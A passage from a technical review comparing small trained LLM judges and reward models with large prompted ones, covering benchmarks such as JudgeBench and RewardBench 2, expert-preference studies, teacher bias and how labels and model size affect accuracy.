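| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, untrained | 50.6% | 59.8% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, trained | 75.5% | 70.1% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 53.9% | 54.5% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 82.0% | 69.5% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, prompted | 80.6% | 71.3% | 81.4% |

The trained judges easily beat GPT-4.1 but scored below GPT-5. On the overall rating, training closed 65% of the gap to GPT-5 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 79% for the 14-billion-parameter one. GPT-5's lead of about 11 points over the smaller judge is clearly larger than chance would produce, but its lead of 6.5 points over the larger judge is less certain with so few pairs.

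On contribution, the trained judges matched the large models, with all four scoring between 69.5% and 71.3%. Their results would be this close if all four had reached the agreement ceiling. Reviewers may be too inconsistent about which work will prove useful for any judge to predict their scores much better. Doctoral-level researchers who compared 100 pairs agreed with LigBench's judge more often on contribution (79%) than on soundness (73%) or the overall rating (71%). The low accuracy against reviewers' scores may therefore be due more to the scores than to the judges.

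Wang and colleagues did not report results for a version trained on verdicts alone, so it is unknown how much the 72-billion-parameter model's reasoning helped. That model already had the answers, so it may have written plausible justifications that had little to do with why reviewers preferred a paper. Wang and colleagues also did not report its own accuracy as a judge, which might have been no better than the accuracy, before training, of the models that learned from its reasoning.

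GPT-5's 82% is surprisingly high. The prompted models that Zheng and colleagues tested on ICLR papers were right about 60% of the time, and on this test GPT-4.1 was barely better than chance. GPT-5 is much better at reasoning, and the descriptions here include methods and experimental designs that abstracts often leave out. But all the papers and their reviews were public before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Zhao and colleagues tested only on the newest submissions because older ones may have been in a language model's training data. If GPT-5 did better here because it was trained on some of the papers, its advantage would be smaller on new ideas, which are the ones people want a judge for. A test on papers submitted after every model's release would show whether it is.

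### One researcher's taste

A conference score averages several reviewers' ratings, which hides any differences between them. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) preserves the differences between its raters. It collected 400 real requests for research ideas and had five language models, ranging from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.6 Sol, answer each one. Two PhD researchers each rated all 2,000 ideas from −2 to 2 by how much they liked them. Three prompted models, GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also rated the ideas.

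The researchers trained five reward models, one for each rater, from the same Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. The training compares all five ideas for a request at once. It converts the rater's ratings into shares of 100%, so ratings of 2, 1, 0, 0 and −1 become about 85%, 12%, 2%, 2% and 0.2%. It converts the model's scores in the same way and penalises the difference between the two sets of shares. A second, smaller penalty keeps the scores close to the actual ratings.

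Each reward model learned from 320 requests. On the other 80, it had to pick the idea in each pair that a given person had rated higher:

| Trained on the ratings of | Accuracy for PhD 1 | Accuracy for PhD 2 |
|---|---|---|
| PhD 1 | 76.6% | 74.6% |
| PhD 2 | 74.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

A model trained on a person's own ratings predicted that person best, but only by 1.9 points for PhD 1 and 5.3 for PhD 2. Each figure comes from at most 800 pairs, so the smaller advantage could easily be chance. Both are also slightly inflated, because Gu and colleagues chose which stage of training to keep by checking accuracy on the same 80 requests. Only the model trained on the person's own ratings was chosen for its agreement with that person.

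A model trained on the other PhD researcher kept 93% of the accuracy above chance (50%) for PhD 1 and 82% for PhD 2, so most of what the reward models learned was common to both people. This is reassuring for judges trained largely on one expert, such as the judge of philosophical critiques, which learned mainly from Cooper's ratings. But these two researchers took part in an earlier pilot within the same lab, and colleagues probably have more similar taste than strangers in the same field.

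Some of what people's tastes have in common may also be shallow. The five ideas for each request came from models of very different ability, so a reward model could do fairly well by recognising which model wrote an idea, as a judge of prose might by spotting machine style. Ideas from a single source would test more strictly whether two people's tastes differ, because the reward model would have to judge the content of the ideas.

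The models trained on other models' ratings did much worse. The one trained on Haiku's ratings picked PhD 2's preferred idea only 46% of the time, which is below chance, although it predicted Haiku's own ratings 91.7% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the prompted models scored six separate qualities, such as novelty and feasibility, instead of how much they liked an idea, and the reward models trained on their scores also read a literature review that the others did not. Even so, the drop from 75% to 46% is far larger than the difference between the two people. Another researcher's ratings were much better than a language model's for training a model to predict a particular researcher's preferences.

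In this small sample, "expert judgement" was therefore close to a single target, though not quite one. A funding panel wants the part its members share, so it makes sense to pool ratings from several people to keep one person's preferences from dominating. A researcher choosing what to work on next may care about the remaining few points, and would have to do the rating themselves. Gong and colleagues' editors hardly agreed on the exact tier of a proposal, which suggests that those few points could be many more for experts who work in different places and use the rating scale differently.

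## General-purpose judges on public benchmarks

The judges of papers and research ideas each assessed one kind of work. A general-purpose judge compares answers to almost anything people ask a chatbot, from a proof to a recipe. Small trained models have matched or beaten much larger prompted ones on several public benchmarks for these judges. But hardly any of the verdicts in the benchmarks come from experts, so the results are better evidence of how well the models spot mistakes than of how well they match expert judgement.

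### Where the correct answers come from

The 2024 and 2025 benchmarks PPE, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 are still widely used. *Diffusion Reward Models* (September 2026) uses all three.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) from two sources. The first is 16,038 votes by 6,120 visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and pick the better answer. The second is 2,555 questions from existing tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, programming and following instructions. A model answered each question 32 times, a program checked the answers, and each test pair contains one right answer and one wrong one. Frick and colleagues used no expert annotators, to avoid introducing bias. They assume that an expert would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one.

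*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) has 350 pairs of answers: 154 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. Both answers in a pair come from the same model, so their style gives little indication of which is right, and the pairs are labeled using an answer key. This selection makes the pairs especially hard for GPT-4o to judge. When Tan and colleagues built a second set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge went from 8 points above GPT-4o's to 9 points below. The original set therefore favors a small judge when it is compared with GPT-4o.

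*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 requests, most of them real, previously unpublished messages to a chatbot. For most requests, the judge has to give the highest score to the one right answer out of four, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

| Domain | Requests | How the researchers decided which answers were right |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | two language models had to agree |
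| Precise instructions | 160 | a program checked rules such as "answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | the majority answer, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written rules, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered request |
| Ties | 102 | the researchers wrote questions with several right answers |

Only the 343 requests on precise instructions and mathematics have answers that a program or calculation can check. The factuality judgments came from language models. For the focus category, the researchers checked that their method of producing off-topic answers worked but did not check every item.

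None of the three benchmarks is based on experts choosing between two sound answers, as the teachers did with pupils' essays, though experts may have written some of the exam questions.

### Leading scores

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an 8-billion-parameter reward model, trained at the Chinese company Skywork AI, that was one of the strongest small judges on these tests in 2025. The table compares it with leading prompted models of the same year. The GPT-5 scores come from *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), and the DeepSeek-R1 score comes from Whitehouse and colleagues.

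| Test | Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | Leading prompted model |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 84.1% | 79.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| JudgeBench | 78.6% | 84.9% (GPT-5) |
| PPE, checkable answers | 83.4% | 87.0% (GPT-5) |
| PPE, visitors' votes | 77.3% | 68.0% (DeepSeek-R1) |

OpenAI and Google have since released much stronger models, so the best prompted scores are probably higher now. The 78.6% counts all 350 JudgeBench pairs equally. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report 80.0% because they average the scores for the four subjects. An experimental version of the small judge, trained on extra pairs whose labels the researchers had reversed, scored two to four points higher on each test.

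The JudgeBench comparison favors the small judge. A judge that is shown both answers at once has to pick the right one in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. The small judge, a Skywork model, scores each answer separately, so order can't affect it and guessing gives 50%. Suppose that a judge shown both answers reliably picks the right one for some pairs and guesses independently in each order on the rest. GPT-5's 84.9% would then mean that it judged 80% of the pairs without guessing, and it would have scored 90% if guessing had been right half the time. Likewise, gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters, would rise from 70.3% to 80%, about level with the small judge.

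The same correction weakens an earlier conclusion by Tan and colleagues that reward models perform about as well as much more powerful language models. They based it partly on an older Skywork reward model with 27 billion parameters, which scored 64.3%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the same allowance for guessing, Claude would have scored about 76%.

On RewardBench 2, the small judge scored 4.6 points higher overall than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of that lead comes from the focus domain, where it was 18 points ahead. It was also about 9 points ahead on factuality and safety, but 12 points behind on mathematics. Without focus, its overall lead would shrink to 2 points.

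### Labels from people and models together

Skywork's labels come from 40 million comparisons that Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected from more than 40 public sources. They used people and models to find the comparisons with reliable labels.

In the first stage, annotators checked a small set of pairs by hand. The researchers trained a reward model, tested it on the hand-checked pairs and looked for new pairs similar to the ones it got wrong. A group of large language models labelled the new pairs, with similar hand-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, which involved no people, the researchers kept a pair's existing label if the reward model agreed with it, and otherwise used the large models to choose the label. They trained the final judges on 26 million pairs.

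In an experiment on the first round, the trained judge's average score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone filtered the new pairs, and by 2.3 points when people did. Showing the language models similar hand-checked pairs added 0.9 points to what they achieved alone, at very little cost.

The benefit depended on how the annotators worked. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the judge by 0.4 points, which is not a clear gain because the sets of pairs in this test already differed by up to 0.6 points. Notes on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, which required annotators to look up factual claims and have code run but still make the final decision themselves, raised it to 3.2 points. Most of the value of these human labels therefore came from careful checking, whereas the writers'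 edits and the investors' verdicts were valuable because of who gave them.

The smallest Skywork judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, averaged 70.9% over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4% for GPT-4o. The 1.7-billion version averaged 75.2%, compared with 73.8% for the best earlier open reward model, which has 70 billion parameters. That larger model still scored 8 points higher on RewardBench 2.

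The starting model matters as well as the labels. Of the judges trained on the 26 million pairs, the best started from Llama 3.1 and averaged 85.8%, while one that started from a Qwen3 model of the same size averaged 79.3%. Malik and colleagues also found that the choice of starting model matters, even within one model family. Training on so many public pairs also makes overlap with a benchmark more likely. Tan and colleagues suspected such overlap with the original RewardBench, where the best reward models scored up to 97% on reasoning.

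Judges that score high on general benchmarks do not necessarily do well on matters of taste. On the writing quality benchmark, an earlier Skywork model did much worse than the far smaller judge trained on professional writers' edits.

### Labels without people

The J1 judges were trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs that no person had compared. In the 5,000 pairs on mathematics problems, the worse answer was one that did not reach the known solution.

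The 8-billion-parameter J1 judge scored below a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama on PPE and on JudgeBench (42.0% against 48.6%). It scored above the larger model on the original RewardBench (85.7% against 85.4%) and on RM-Bench (73.4% against 69.5%), which tests whether style misleads a judge.

The 70-billion-parameter J1 judge is small only in comparison with DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. It beat R1 on RewardBench, 93.3% to 90.6%, but lost on JudgeBench, 60.0% to 68.9%. On PPE, training with constructed labels raised its accuracy on checkable answers from 65.7% to 72.9%, but its agreement with visitors' votes only from 65.9% to 66.3%. Training it to avoid wrong answers apparently did almost nothing to improve its predictions of which answers people like.

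Xu and colleagues at Salesforce used far more data, 2.5 million examples, to train two judges called FARE. Of these, 1.4 million came from existing datasets labelled by people and leading models. The researchers made the rest by putting errors into correct function calls (the commands a model uses to run a tool) and by grading 12 models' answers to questions with known solutions. About a third of the examples are comparisons of two answers. In the others, the judge scores an answer, finds a wrong step or decides whether a solution is correct.

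In training, the model writes four judgements of each example. The researchers keep one that reaches the right verdict and train the model to imitate it. The improved model then judges the next batch. The model learns from its own reasoning, so no larger model has to supply explanations.

| Model | JudgeBench | PPE, checkable answers | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARE, 8 billion | 55.7% | 63.8% | 80.3% |
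| Qwen3, 8 billion, prompted | 52.3% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| FARE, 20 billion | 64.3% | 74.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion, prompted | 59.4% | 71.7% | 61.3% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion, prompted | 70.3% | 77.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 84.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

The larger FARE judge was trained from the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss, so comparing the two in the table shows the effect of training. On JudgeBench, training closed 45% of the gap between the original model and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss, but only 19% of the gap to GPT-5. With 350 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about five points, so even the gain over the original model is uncertain. On tool use, both FARE judges scored higher than the 120-billion-parameter model after training and matched or beat GPT-5. Many of the constructed training examples were about tool use.

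The difference makes sense if models learn a standard from labels more easily than they learn to solve problems. Judging a pair on JudgeBench mostly requires solving the problem. Tan and colleagues had four large models answer the questions and judge the pairs. GPT-4o solved 54.6% of the questions and judged 56.6% of the pairs correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 64% and 65% on each. This may be why training on 256 human labels greatly improved a judge's accuracy on LLMBar but not on JudgeBench. The rules for a valid function call are much easier to learn from examples than the ability to solve these problems.

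### Judges with 150 and 400 million parameters

*Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) uses public preference datasets to train two sizes of ModernBERT, the encoder that was also trained on writers' edits. The model is given a request, two answers and a final sentence about which answer is better, with one word missing, and it learns to fill in that word.

Pan trained three 400-million-parameter models, one each for chat, reasoning and safety, and tested them on the original RewardBench. They averaged 86.4%, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored higher than Claude on reasoning (91.2% to 84.7%) and safety (89.3% to 81.6%) but much lower on chat (78.8% to 93.0%). A 70-billion-parameter reward model averaged 91.0% but scored slightly lower on reasoning than the small reasoning model.

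Small models judged better when each specialised in one domain. Three specialists with 150 million parameters each averaged 78.4%, while a single 400-million-parameter model trained on all three domains averaged 75.6%. Pan also tried merging the specialists by averaging their parameters, but the merged model did not work well across all the domains. A user would therefore need to know which domain each pair belongs to before choosing a judge.

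The specialists also judged both answers together, whereas reward models score each answer separately in the official RewardBench test. The original RewardBench is easy by current standards. Malik and colleagues found that leading judges score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2.

### Learning from a larger model

Many small judges learn from the verdicts of a larger model, called the teacher, instead of those of an expert. This is much cheaper, but it limits what the small judge can learn. Expert labels can contain information that no large model has, such as which articles Bridgewater's investors want to read. A teacher's labels can reflect only what the teacher has already learned, including its mistakes, so the main benefit is a cheaper copy of the teacher. The small model may average out some of the teacher's random errors, but it will learn the consistent ones.

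Using the teacher's labels to test a small judge can hide its disagreements with experts. Suppose the teacher agrees with experts on 80% of pairs, and the small judge reproduces 90% of the teacher's verdicts, whether they are right or wrong. The small judge then agrees with experts on 74% of pairs (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), but it scores 90% on a test set the teacher labelled.

In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) compared Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter judge trained on GPT-4's scores, with a GPT-4 model they prompted themselves. On a test that GPT-4 had also scored, Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4's recorded scores, while the prompted model's scores had a correlation of only 0.74. Predicting GPT-4's recorded scores more accurately doesn't make Prometheus the better judge.

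Answer keys avoid this problem because they don't depend on a teacher's opinion. A judge trained on checked answers, as FARE partly was, can in principle become better than any model that helped make its training data. But this works only for questions that have an answer key.

A judge trained on another model's verdicts can also inherit that model's preference for its own writing. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations. They tested it on pairs of answers, one written by GPT-4 and the other by a different model. People preferred GPT-4's answer 62.8% of the time, while the small judge preferred it about 75% of the time.

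The researchers also trained the same model on verdicts from the weaker GPT-3.5. On ordinary tests, training on GPT-4's verdicts produced the better judge. On pairs where GPT-4 had deliberately written a bad answer, that judge was right 18% of the time, compared with 27% for the one trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts. With a second set of training data, the figures were 25% and 31%. All four figures are far below 50%, so the judges tended to prefer polished but wrong answers, and training on GPT-4's verdicts made this worse.

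Liu, Li and colleagues tried to remove GPT-4's biased verdicts by keeping only the examples on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed, but the judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still did worse on the deliberately bad answers. Those explanations tended to praise features of GPT-4's own style, such as detail and extensive citations. The researchers reduced the bias by using a second model to help filter the verdicts and to rewrite the explanations so that they focused on serious faults.

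*RankJudge* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, a newer teacher, also strongly favours its own output when it compares pairs, so a judge trained on its verdicts could well inherit that preference.

### Accuracy outside the training task

The best-known evidence against small judges comes from Huang and colleagues, who tested Prometheus, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J. All four had 7 to 13 billion parameters and came from the early Llama family. They did well on tests resembling their training data. JudgeLM, for example, scored 82.4% on its own test, close to GPT-4's 84.2%.

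The four judges did much worse on other tests. On conversations with several turns, they scored between 49% and 55%, against GPT-4's 67%. On LLMBar's adversarial pairs, where the worse answer looks better, their accuracy ranged from 17% to 47%, while GPT-4's ranged from 64% to 77%. They had also largely stopped responding to new instructions. Asking Auto-J or Prometheus to judge factual accuracy or toxicity instead of overall quality hardly changed their results. Adding examples to JudgeLM's prompt lowered its accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%.

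Huang and colleagues concluded that training had turned general language models into classifiers for one task. They tested this by training a model to choose a category without writing anything. It scored 82.2% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a version that wrote out its verdicts. DeBERTa, a small encoder that can't generate text, scored 81.3%. The three models also agreed with each other far more than with GPT-4. On Auto-J's test, a model that only chose a category scored 47% and one that wrote scored 48%, but DeBERTa scored only 32%.

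They also combined such a small, limited judge with GPT-4, using its verdict when its confidence was high and sending the other cases to GPT-4. The combined system was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone, at half the cost.

These four judges are now dated, and training on broader data has fixed some of their faults. Wang, Xu and colleagues (*Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, 2025) trained judges on 680,000 examples of comparisons, scores and yes-or-no decisions, labelled by people and models. Their 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 80.9% on seven comparison tests, against 76.8% for GPT-4o, and performed well on instructions it had not seen in training. It still trailed GPT-4o at comparing long answers to questions (68.9% to 76.5%), and its scores for single answers agreed less closely with the reference scores.

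Judges with narrower training still fail on unfamiliar tasks. In Xu and colleagues' tests, RM-R1, a judge with 32 billion parameters, scored 54.3% on JudgeBench but 23.9% on tool use, where guessing gives 25%. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with no training as a judge, scored 64.8% on tool use. Qwen3 is newer than the model behind RM-R1, which may explain part of the 41-point difference but probably not all of it.

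Judges also become outdated. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained models of 8 to 24 billion parameters on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On mathematics problems, every judge lost accuracy. Some of the loss may be because stronger models make subtler mistakes, so the gain from retraining on newer answers is a better measure of how outdated a judge is. That gain was up to 7.6 points. Retrained judges were still about as accurate on the old answers.

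Nearly all of these judges were also less accurate on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. With mathematics problems, a judge may have learned the solutions to the training problems, which don't help it judge answers to new ones. The largest judge, with 24 billion parameters, had the largest drop in accuracy.

Studies from 2026 still find the weakness, though some of them test old judges. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) concludes that most specialised judges are too limited for general use, but the one it tests is Prometheus 2, from 2024. *JudgePanel* (2026) compares more of them on JudgeBench, PPE and two other benchmarks and finds that specialised judges do not consistently beat general models. A prompted Llama with 70 billion parameters beat DeepSeek-GRM, a trained judge with 27 billion, on all four. The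 compact judge that *JudgePanel* introduces beat every other model in the comparison, so small judges can avoid this weakness.

Large models also differ in how well they judge. *RankJudge* rates judges of long conversations on a scale like the one used for chess players. Gemma 4, a prompted open model with 31 billion parameters, scored 1,695. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,959 at more than ten times the price, but Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models of its time, scored only 1,510. Someone who needs a cheap general-purpose judge may not have to train one. And when a trained judge beats a single famous model, that model may itself be a poor judge.

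## How much labels, label format and model size each contribute

Most comparisons between a small trained judge and a large prompted one change several things at once. A few experiments change only one thing, so they can show whether extra labels make up for a smaller model.

### The 2020 summarisation experiment

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) measured how accuracy changes with the number of labels and with model size. Paid contractors compared short summaries of Reddit posts. They were trained labelers rather than experts, but on a sample of pairs they agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). The team trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy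 on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8.

At those rates, a model ten times smaller would be about 6 points less accurate, and recovering them would take more than five doublings of the labels:

doublings of labels = log₂(10) × 1.8 / 1.1 ≈ 5.4

increase in labels = 2^5.4 ≈ 43 times

Someone with 8,000 comparisons would need about 350,000, though this is an extrapolation because the experiment covered only three doublings. Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons added about 3.3 points, the same as making the model 3.6 times larger.

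The rate can't simply be applied to current models, because noisy labels prevent accuracy from rising by a fixed amount indefinitely. The labelers agreed with each other on only 72% of the training comparisons, and the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already close to the accuracy of a single person.

Parameter count also predicts ability less well across model families than it did among seven models built in the same way. Among the judges trained on citations, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters beat a Llama model with 8 billion. Within one Qwen family, each doubling of size added about 2.6 points, though under a stricter scoring rule. The training procedure matters too. Stiennon and colleagues trained on their labels for a single pass, whereas the judge of philosophical critiques kept improving over twelve passes through a few hundred ratings.

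### Preferences that did not improve with scale

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with far more data. They used 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, with readers' votes as the labels. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on three kinds of test.

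Models of all sizes improved steadily with more labels on tests containing deliberately flawed answers, such as a false statement or a well-written reply to the wrong question. Only the largest model improved on all the tests that use questions with checkable answers. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two of these tests and got worse on some harder ones, and the smallest model improved on none.

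On preference tests, more labels did not help at any model size, and the 7-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well. These tests used votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena, verdicts from GPT-4, and HelpSteer2, a collection of ratings by trained annotators.

Wang, Lin and colleagues suspect that style is responsible. StackExchange voters somewhat prefer longer answers, and the models at first exaggerated this preference. Early in training, they judged 82% of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. The second figure then rose while the first stayed level, so the models came to rely less on length. That would lower their agreement with Arena visitors and GPT-4, whose preferences depend more on style. When the researchers adjusted for length, lists, headings and bold type, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than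 the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's verdicts.

Style doesn't fully explain this. Even after adjusting for style, more labels did not help, which the researchers call an open question. The adjustment also made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, the test closest to expert judgement, so style can't be why the models failed to improve there.

Overconfidence doesn't explain it either, although it can raise the loss without changing accuracy. For example, a judge that agrees with 70% of the labels has a loss of 0.61 if its two scores always differ by 1, and 0.95 if they always differ by 3. But the style adjustment also rescales the scores, which should remove this effect, and the results still did not improve.

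A simpler possibility is that StackExchange voters and the people behind the tests have different preferences, so even fifteen million votes from one group may contain little information about the other's taste. Wang, Lin and colleagues also suspect such a conflict, but they measure only the part that involves style. If the groups do differ, the result is weak evidence about whether more labels from the right experts would help.

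The same study provides a more direct comparison of labels and size. The researchers fine-tuned the original Qwen models, without the StackExchange training, on HelpSteer2's 7,000 comparisons and on a separate collection of 800,000. These are the accuracies after the adjustment for style:

| Test | 7 billion, 7,000 labels | 72 billion, 7,000 labels | 7 billion, 800,000 labels | 72 billion, 800,000 labels |
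|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena visitors' votes | 63.3% | 64.8% | 66.2% | 68.1% |
| General knowledge | 63.6% | 70.2% | 68.0% | 79.0% |
| Mathematics | 70.7% | 72.8% | 76.6% | 87.8% |

Making the model ten times larger added less than 2 points on visitors' votes, but 7 to 11 points on general knowledge. The small model with many labels beat the large model with few labels on votes and mathematics, but not on knowledge. The two label collections differ in content as well as size, so the number of labels may not explain the whole gain.

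In a cleaner test, the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the 15 million StackExchange votes before being fine-tuned on the same 7,000 comparisons. This raised its score on visitors' votes from 63.3% to 64.9%, level with the 72-billion-parameter model trained without the StackExchange votes. Labels that were free to collect therefore improved preference prediction as much as a tenfold increase in model size. On general knowledge, they raised the smaller model's score only to 66.5%, which closed less than half of its gap with the larger model.

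### Ratings and comparisons of the same answers

Most comparisons of label formats also change the items being labeled or the people labeling them. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *HelpSteer2-Preference* by having annotators rate two answers from 1 to 5 and then say which was better and by how much. They trained the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each set of labels and tested both versions on the original RewardBench.

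| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Comparisons | 91.5% |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then weighted comparisons | 93.7% |

The weighting multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether annotators judged the winner slightly better, better or much better. Plain comparisons did a little worse than ratings, but including the strength of each preference removed most of the difference. Using both formats gave the best result. They contain partly different information, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs they had rated equally helpful.

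Training on the annotators' explanations did not help. A judge trained to write them before its verdict scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for one trained to give only the verdict.

### Pairs built from single labels

The format made a much larger difference in *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3-8B to answer six yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer is correct or contains criminal content. Each score below is the average of the F1 scores for the "yes" and "no" cases.

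| Judge | Average over six questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 74.5 |
| Trained on pairs | 75.9 |
| Trained on single answers | 87.9 |
| Trained on both | 90.4 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, prompted | 78.6 |

Four of the questions use labels that came with public datasets. For correctness, the dataset includes a right and a wrong answer to each question. For whether a text reads as AI-written, the label is the majority vote of five language models. The researchers did not recruit experts for any of these labels.

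No person compared the pairs either. For each request, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a second answer meant to deserve the opposite label from the original. For example, it paired instructions for picking pockets with a refusal to give them. DeepSeek-R1 then judged each pair in both orders, and if it didn't pick the right answer both times, DeepSeek-V3.2 tried again. The label for each pair therefore comes from the label on the original answer.

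Training on pairs alone hardly helped because the test used single answers. A judge can learn that a refusal is better than instructions without learning the cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers. Prompted models had the same trouble with the tiers of social science journals. This is a good reason to train a judge in the format people will use, but it doesn't show that comparisons are worse for ranking.

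Training on pairs as well as single answers improved the score on all six questions, by 2.5 points on average. The format may not be the cause, because the combined training set was about twice as large and included newly written answers. The researchers did not train any version on those new answers as single, labelled items, which would have separated the effect of the format from that of the extra data. They also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance.

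The researchers also trained one model on single answers and another on pairs, then averaged their parameters. An earlier judge, Prometheus 2, had done better with averaging than with joint training. Here the averaged model scored 86.6, below the model trained only on single answers. Averaging moves every parameter the same fraction of the way towards the model trained on pairs, even parameters for which the pairs contain no useful information. Joint training can leave those parameters at the values learned from single answers. The researchers expect averaging to work better when the two sets of labels come from different items, as with Prometheus 2, because the two models' random errors then partly cancel.

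The small judge's 11.8-point lead over Gemini, the best prompted model, also needs some qualification. On whether a text reads as AI-written, GPT 5.6 scored 35.9. That test has equal numbers of texts with each label, so a judge that gave every text the same verdict would score 33. GPT 5.6 may have been able to tell the texts apart but put the cutoff in the wrong place. Without that question, the small judge averages 93.6 and GPT 5.6, then the best prompted model, averages 84.1. The small judge's correctness score may also be inflated, because the training data could include the wrong answer to a question whose right answer was in the test.

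### Larger models and experts on counterspeech

Counterspeech means replying to hateful messages to challenge them instead of removing them. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 open models of 7 to 141 billion parameters without training them further. It compared the models' verdicts with five experts' scores for the relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and suitability of 1,400 replies.

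Two models from each of six families gave 72 matched comparisons of a larger and a smaller model. When the models compared two replies to the same message, the larger one agreed more with the experts in 46 of the 72 cases. When they compared replies to different messages, it did so in 59 of 72. Both results are statistically significant, although the cases are not fully independent because they involve the same 12 models. When the models scored single replies, the larger one did better in 32 cases and worse in 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

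Agreement with the experts was low at every size. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the best model reached 0.19 for single scores and 0.25 for comparisons. The models agreed much more with each other. When judging the coherence of replies to the same message, OLMo 2 32B had an agreement of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.21 with the experts. OLMo also agreed more with large models than with small ones. Increasing size may therefore move models toward a shared standard without bringing them much closer to the experts.

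Asking for comparisons instead of scores gave no significant advantage. The largest Qwen model did better on coherence when its choices came from its separate scores for each reply (0.35) than when it compared the replies directly (0.25). This seems to conflict with the results on pupils' essays and on writing in many languages, where seeing two items together helped.

However, the experts in the counterspeech study scored each reply separately rather than comparing replies. Alali and colleagues derived the correct choice in each pair from those scores, and about half the pairs of replies to the same message were ties. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, people often had a consistent preference between answers with equal ratings. If that is also true of counterspeech, a model that noticed a real difference between two replies with equal scores would have been marked wrong. On the other hand, several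 models gave almost every reply the same score, which made single scoring look worse. A fair test of the two formats would need experts to compare the replies as well as score them.

### Wrong labels

The cheapest way to get more labels is usually to accept less reliable ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how this affects accuracy by reversing some of the labels in a public collection of comparisons before training reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but reversing half of them reduced it to chance.

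Statistics suggests a rough rule for such cases. If a share e of labels is reversed at random, each label about a close pair contains

(1 − 2e)²

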